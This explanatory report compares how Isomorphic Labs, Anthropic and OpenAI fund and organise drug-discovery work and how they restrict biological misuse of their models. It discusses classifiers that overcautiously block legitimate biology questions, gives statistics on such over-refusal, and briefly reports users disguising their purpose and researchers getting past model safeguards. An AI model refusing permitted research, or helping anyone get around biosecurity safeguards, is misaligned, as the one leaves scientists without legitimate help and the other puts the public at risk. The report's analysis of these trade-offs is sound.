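| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | All earlier investors, Andreessen Horowitz, several other new ones |

Isomorphic Labs is less independent of Alphabet than the list suggests, because GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's own investment firms. MGX, Temasek and the UK fund are state-backed, so closing the company would also embarrass governments.

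More than nine tenths of the money came in the two rounds of 2026, so most of it is probably still unspent. The total raised shows how much investors were willing to risk, and only later accounts will show how much the company has put into drugs. Isomorphic Labs did not disclose its valuation in November. According to Dina, Bloomberg had reported about $50 billion. At that valuation, the new investors and Alphabet together would have paid for roughly a tenth of the company.

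Hassabis wants to use the money to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including large biological drugs, and to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". He presumably means designing them, since the FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year from all companies. Estimates of the cost of one approved drug, including the failures, usually run from $1 billion to $3 billion, so $7.7 billion would pay for between two and eight. Isomorphic Labs will therefore have to license out most of its drugs, raise much more money or develop drugs far more cheaply than the rest of the industry.

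Isomorphic Labs has its headquarters in London and offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Lausanne, Switzerland. It gave no headcount in either of its 2026 funding announcements. In May, it said the money would support its "existing hiring targets" for specialists in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work, but it did not give the targets (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The clinical hires are the strongest sign of its commitment to medicine, because a company has little use for people who run trials unless it expects to have a drug to test, whereas machine learning researchers could move to Google DeepMind.

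For Alphabet, the stake is much smaller. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so even if it had supplied all $7.7 billion, that would have been about a week's revenue. Hassabis also divides his time between running Isomorphic Labs and Google DeepMind, which limits his commitment to Isomorphic.

### Coefficient Bio

Anthropic's largest known purchase in medicine is Coefficient Bio, a New York startup that was building AI models for biological research. Muppidi and Palazzolo (2026) first reported the deal on 2 April in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, citing one person who knew about it. A day later, Newcomer (2026) reported in *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* that the price was just over $400 million in stock. He had obtained a letter to investors from Dimension, the venture capital firm that owned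 half of the startup.

Coefficient was eight months old. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*, citing the database PitchBook, reports that it had six employees. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, puts the team at fewer than ten, most of them former computational biologists at the drug company Genentech. Anthropic therefore paid between $40 million and $70 million per person. A company that young can't have had much else to sell, so the price mainly reflects how much Anthropic wanted these people, at a time when AI companies were paying extraordinary sums for researchers.

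Anthropic paid for the deal entirely in shares. At the $380 billion valuation investors set in February, existing owners gave up about 0.1% of the company.

Coefficient's staff joined the healthcare and life sciences group under Kauderer-Abrams. This group makes tools for the biotechnology industry, from drug discovery to selling an approved drug, so the purchase was not only for Anthropic's own drug programs, which it announced almost three months later. The group's headcount and budget are unclear. Anthropic has since added Mithril Medicine and its founder.

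Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Biotech in January that healthcare and life sciences were one of Anthropic's largest strategic bets, but that is hard to see in the known sums. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it paid a little over two days' revenue for Coefficient. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about 2,000 times what it paid for Coefficient. Some of that computing will run Claude Science and biology research, but Anthropic would need nearly all of it even without that work.

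### John Jumper and the laboratory

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, is Anthropic's most famous recruit from biology. He announced in June that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years, and both companies confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). He planned to rest before starting, and Anthropic presented Claude Science less than two weeks after his announcement, so he can have had little or no part in building it.

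It isn't clear what Jumper works on at Anthropic, so his hiring may not be a commitment to medicine. AlphaFold was an achievement in machine learning as well as biology, and someone who can train such a model could be just as useful on Claude itself. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, had left for OpenAI the day before, so Jumper's move may be part of a general contest for AI researchers. If he does work on biology, he is probably worth more to Anthropic than the whole Coefficient team.

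The new biology laboratory is also only a partial commitment to drugs. A spokesperson told Reuters that it was "not for drug discovery specifically", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. Anthropic plans to have Claude control robots there. In August it released the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI models to operate laboratory equipment, which outside institutes are also testing. The laboratory can therefore help Anthropic develop a product for other laboratories.

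Anthropic also keeps its costs down by sharing the work. Kauderer-Abrams described a mix of experiments in the company's own facilities and with outside partners, which he called typical of biotechnology companies, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026). This is sensible, but Anthropic could end a contract with an outside laboratory more easily than it could close its own.

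The biological discovery Anthropic has promoted most is an enzyme system with similarities to CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that some scientists thought the company had overstated the discovery's importance. The work is basic biology that might one day give researchers a new tool, and it suggests that Anthropic's interest in biology is wider than its two muscular dystrophy programs.

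### What OpenAI has bought

OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October 2026 and did not disclose the price. The startup makes agents that monitor studies for drug companies, track program timelines and warn of delays. Its team and technology are joining Rosalind. Of the purchases described here, this one most directly targets the organizational delays that take up so much of drug development. However, it supports a product for customers and doesn't make OpenAI a drug developer.

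In January 2026, days after announcing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI bought Torch, a four-person startup that gathered a patient's medical data in one place, reportedly for up to $100 million. OpenAI's revenue was then running at more than $20 billion a year, so the purchase cost less than two days' revenue, about the same share of revenue as Anthropic paid for Coefficient.

OpenAI's health work includes health products, run by Ashley Alexander, and life sciences research, led by Joy Jiao. A headcount would be hard to interpret even if OpenAI published one, because much of ChatGPT Health depends on engineers who make the model more accurate and the app more secure for all ChatGPT users.

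OpenAI has also staked its reputation. A bad answer about chest pain can harm a user and damage trust in ChatGPT, the source of much of the company's revenue. Anthropic's drug programs carry no comparable risk yet, since nobody has taken one of its drugs.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned about 26% of the company after its reorganization in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation pledged $25 billion for health and curing diseases and for protection against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or set a deadline for spending it.

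Half of the OpenAI foundation's $25 billion pledge would exceed everything Isomorphic Labs has raised. The pledge should be counted separately from OpenAI's own spending, because a foundation can pay for research that will never earn anything, such as a dataset that every laboratory may use, and because the pledge doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT Health or GPT-Rosalind survives. It does depend on OpenAI's share price, since most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. If they lost 80% of their value, the pledge would take up nearly the whole stake.

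The pledge is also the stake closest to the neglected diseases that Anthropic has chosen, because grants can fund work that no company expects to profit from. However, the foundation still has to pay out the money.

### The sums beside the companies

| Commitment | Amount | Compared with the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs' three rounds | $7.7 billion raised | All of Isomorphic Labs' business; about a week of Alphabet's 2025 revenue |
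| Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio | Just over $400 million, in shares | About two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| OpenAI's purchase of Torch | Up to $100 million, as reported | Less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio | Undisclosed | Unknown |
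| OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion, shared with another cause | About a fifth of its OpenAI stake in October 2025 |

The table mixes money raised, money spent and money promised, so the amounts can't be ranked. It also leaves out salaries and computing, which probably cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than the purchases do. Even so, the gap is very wide. Anthropic would have to spend about $670 million a year on medicine to reach 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

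### Promises with dates

A public deadline can also commit a company, because missing it is embarrassing. Only Isomorphic Labs, of the three, has set a date for testing its drugs in people and then missed it. Dina reports that in November Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target but said there would be more to announce in 2027. Missing the date did the company little financial harm, since it raised $7.1 billion in the following year. Investors evidently cared more about the technology and the people than about the schedule.

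Anthropic has been more careful. Its earliest date for a first human trial, the end of 2028, is conditional and closer to a forecast than a promise. Its broader hopes have no dates. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus passage on diseases that AI might cure, which names cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. No one could ever show that Anthropic had broken a promise with no date, so the company risks nothing by making it.

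OpenAI has said that a new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years and that it hopes AI can shorten this, according to Mills. Unlike Narasimhan, it hasn't given a number of years for that hope.

### How easily could each company leave?

ChatGPT Health would be the easiest to withdraw. OpenAI would have to delete the synced records and end its agreement with b.well, but hospitals would still have the original records, and people would go on asking ChatGPT about their health. Google set a precedent when it closed Google Health, its first personal health record service, at the start of 2012, less than four years after opening it. It gave users another year to download their data. Leaving the hospital business would be harder for OpenAI, because hospitals have contracts and have connected ChatGPT to their records systems.

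Anthropic could also stop its drug programs quickly. Outside laboratories did Mithril's experiments, so Anthropic would mainly have to end contracts and reassign a few people. It could sell the antibody or give it to a charity. Claude Science would be somewhat harder to drop, since drug companies are starting to build their work around it, but it runs on the same models as Anthropic's other products and costs little extra to keep.

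Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It doesn't mention medicine, so it wouldn't prevent the company from dropping its drug programs. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders would struggle to force the company to drop or keep the programs.

That control could make the commitment last longer than its size suggests. The News International reports that Anthropic's interest in overlooked diseases comes partly from chief executive Dario Amodei's experience of his father's illness. A founder with a personal reason and a secure position can keep a small, unprofitable program going for years, but could also lose interest, and outsiders can't judge which is more likely.

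For Isomorphic Labs, leaving medicine would mean closing or becoming a different company. It would have to settle its agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and MSD, and most of its chemists would need new jobs. Its models might still be used, since Google DeepMind or a drug company would probably want them. Alphabet has closed subsidiaries before, even ones with outside investors. In 2021 it shut down Loon, which provided internet access from balloons, two years after a SoftBank venture invested $125 million. Isomorphic Labs has much more money than Loon ever had, so it could probably continue for years even if Alphabet stopped investing.

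Large purchases don't guarantee that a company will stay in medicine either. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies for Watson Health, its attempt to bring AI into medicine, then sold most of the business in 2022, reportedly for little more than $1 billion. Measured by spending, IBM was far more committed than Anthropic or OpenAI is now.

A company can also be sincere about a small program. Early work on a rare disease doesn't need billions, and Mithril got as far as treating mice with one full-time employee. Spending more at that stage might only have added managers. Continuing will cost much more if the antibody is ready for patients. Once children are taking the drug, stopping for business reasons would also mean abandoning people who had agreed to take part. Neither Anthropic nor the well-funded Isomorphic Labs has had to make that commitment to patients yet.

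## How does each company limit dangerous uses of its biology tools?

Anthropic filters what the public can ask its strongest models about biology and gives fuller access to scientists it has vetted. OpenAI reserves its specialized biology model for approved organizations. Isomorphic Labs doesn't let anyone outside the company run IsoDDE, though probably mainly for commercial reasons.

### Why the same skills can heal or harm

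Medical research often involves dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and someone planning an attack could send requests for help with such work that look much the same.

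AI adds to the risk mainly by replacing expertise. Designing a protein used to take a specialist, and working out why an experiment had failed usually took experienced colleagues. An agent that gives a small biotechnology company this knowledge could give it to a malicious group too. The group would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so a capable model doesn't let just anyone make a weapon. But Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5, the public model it released in June 2026, could give such a group significant help that it couldn't find elsewhere.

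Governments are also a concern. Anthropic cites a 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

### Anthropic's filters

At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. It uses classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers for restricted subjects. When a classifier finds one, the software passes the request to a less capable Opus model, which knows less biology and replies instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

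Complaints began immediately, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, yet biology and chemistry were among the subjects it rerouted. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, liked the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", Fortune (2026) reported. The filters also caught people asking about symptoms or laboratory results, although Anthropic lets users connect their medical records.

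Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration, but that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. This is a reasonable defense of a temporary measure, but biologists bore most of the burden of a decision that mainly benefited other users.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the filter. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet.

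Patients, students and clinicians gained the most. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so some harmless questions close to these subjects would still be passed on too. It acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people, because they far outnumber malicious ones. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious and the filter wrongly stopped 1% of the others, it would stop about 1,000 honest requests for every malicious one.

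### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names. Fable is the public version, and Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to a small group that defends computer systems and promised wider access later. By 27 August, it had enrolled the first participants in a program for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government.

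Anthropic has since opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets researchers apply to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology. By mid-November the program included Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scientists who pass the review can now use the company's best released model for drug research, which almost none could do in August.

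OpenAI has required approval to use GPT-Rosalind since its launch. At first it accepted only companies and other large organizations in the United States. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure system.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how organizations get access as of November. An authorized employee verifies the organization and describes the planned research. If OpenAI approves, an administrator accepts the terms and chooses which colleagues may use the model. They may use it only for internal work, so a company can't build it into a product for customers. Access through OpenAI's programming interface requires a separate review.

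OpenAI offers two levels of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has so far given to a limited number of organizations. An organization with Discovery access has to pass another review to get Research access.

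OpenAI also vets organizations that want to use its general models for biology, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Teams working on biodefense, such as detecting outbreaks or developing medical countermeasures, can apply to use GPT-Rosalind for free through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

| Developer | Without vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable, with sensitive biology blocked; Opus | Mythos, and Opus and Sonnet with fewer restrictions |
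| OpenAI | General models with standard safeguards; Rosalind Workbench | General models with fewer restrictions; GPT-Rosalind at two levels |
| Isomorphic Labs | No access to IsoDDE | Joint drug programs that use IsoDDE |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 3 on a website, for non-commercial use | The AlphaFold 3 model itself, for academics |

### What the limits cost honest scientists

The drawback of these limits is clearest in Claude Science, whose subscribers couldn't design proteins with Anthropic's strongest public model in August. Winners of the rare disease grants faced the same limit.

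How much a scientist loses by being limited to Opus instead of Mythos depends on the task. On Anthropic's protein design benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, below Mythos 5.2's 85.1% but above the previous Mythos model's score. By that measure, a protein designer limited to Opus would lose little. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so a scientist without verification may get less help from it.

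The difference is larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well agents carry out scientific research. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, compared with 58.7% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, so the filters have little effect on science as a whole and almost exclusively hinder people who work in the restricted fields.

Vetting can also exclude people whose work is harmless. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities, and approval for one laboratory doesn't cover people in another just because they have an email address from the same university. A group in Brazil that studies Chagas disease would need its institution to have a business agreement with OpenAI. Such conditions are easy for large drug companies to meet but shut out many researchers who study neglected tropical diseases.

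OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It defends the safeguards as a conservative approach to research that could also do harm, but offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

Safety monitoring also reduces confidentiality, because Anthropic stores Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which automated checks run on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Anthropic has announced no such exception for life scientists.

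### What secrecy protects at Isomorphic Labs

Keeping IsoDDE in-house mainly protects Isomorphic Labs' business. If rivals could run it, they could look for the same hidden pockets and design competing drugs. It also improves safety because the public can't use IsoDDE to design something harmful. Employees, partners and thieves could still misuse it, but that is far fewer people to watch than the users of a public model.

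IsoDDE is probably also less useful than Claude to someone without training. It predicts how molecules fit together, but the user has to know what to do with the prediction. Claude and GPT-Rosalind can explain a result and plan the next experiment.

Commercial and safety reasons for restricting access can overlap, as they did in Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3. In May 2024, DeepMind published the research without the code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that capped daily predictions, offered a short list of drug-like molecules and barred commercial use. Many researchers protested that they couldn't check or build on the work. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained model, again for non-commercial use only.

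The ban on commercial use and the short list of molecules mainly protected Isomorphic Labs, since a drug company couldn't use the website to test its own compounds. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* in 2024 that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts about the model, including biosecurity specialists. A website's operator can watch for suspicious requests and stop them, which nobody can do once a user has downloaded a model.

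Any safety benefit from these restrictions has shrunk, because open models such as Boltz-2 and OpenDDE now have many of IsoDDE's abilities. Secrecy still keeps others from using the parts of IsoDDE that nobody has publicly matched, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how dangerous those parts might be.

### Do the limits work?

On 10 September, Anthropic announced that it had closed the accounts of scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the users had evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant to make a weapon.

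These cases show that monitoring can catch suspicious users, but also that trained scientists can make some progress by hiding who they are. The cases don't show how many other suspicious users Anthropic has missed.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters are poorly suited to biology. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter may miss a dangerous design that is truly new. They propose checking the user instead, much as banks must verify customers to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and the developer would monitor how those scientists used the tools.

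Anthropic's filter partly avoids this objection by blocking whole subjects, so it doesn't need to predict what a particular protein would do. But blocking whole subjects also stops a lot of legitimate work. The September cases support the argument for checking identity, since the users looked suspicious partly because their locations were hidden. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now combine vetting with filters, which seems better than relying on either alone. Vetting can still fail, because a dangerous person may work at a respectable institution.

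The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested, though this was getting harder. They needed minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but hours for another model released six months later. Graham Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that outside researchers also got past Fable 5's safeguards, in cybersecurity rather than biology, and that temporary US export controls followed.

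When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, it reported that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but it didn't say how many got through. The 85% reduction in fallbacks isn't evidence that people are still safe, because a filter that never stopped anyone would reduce fallbacks by 100%.

Filters on Claude also don't apply to the specialist design models. Many of these are free to download, and in September Anthropic released faster versions of more than 30. Anthropic restricts the agent that can run them for someone without the expertise. This probably makes misuse harder, but a skilled person can still use the models directly.

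In its own laboratory, Anthropic works only at the two lowest of the four standard biosafety levels and doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). For now, human scientists do all the physical work. Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic described no outside oversight when it set out these limits. US rules generally require institutions that receive federal money for genetic engineering research to have a biosafety committee, but a privately funded company may not need one.

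On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider its current filters good enough for models after Fable 5.2. The pause applies to general release, so vetted scientists may get the next model before the public.
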